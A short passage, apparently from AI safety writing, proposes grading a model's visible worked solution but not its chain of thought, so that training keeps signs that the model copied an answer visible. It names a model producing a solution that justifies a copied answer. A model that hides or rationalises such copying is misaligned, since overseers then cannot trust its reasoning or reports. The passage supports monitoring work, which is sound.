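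A developer who wants both benefits could grade the steps of the worked solution that the user sees, but not the chain of thought before it. The solution might still justify an answer that the model had copied, but training would be less likely to remove signs of the copying from the chain of thought.
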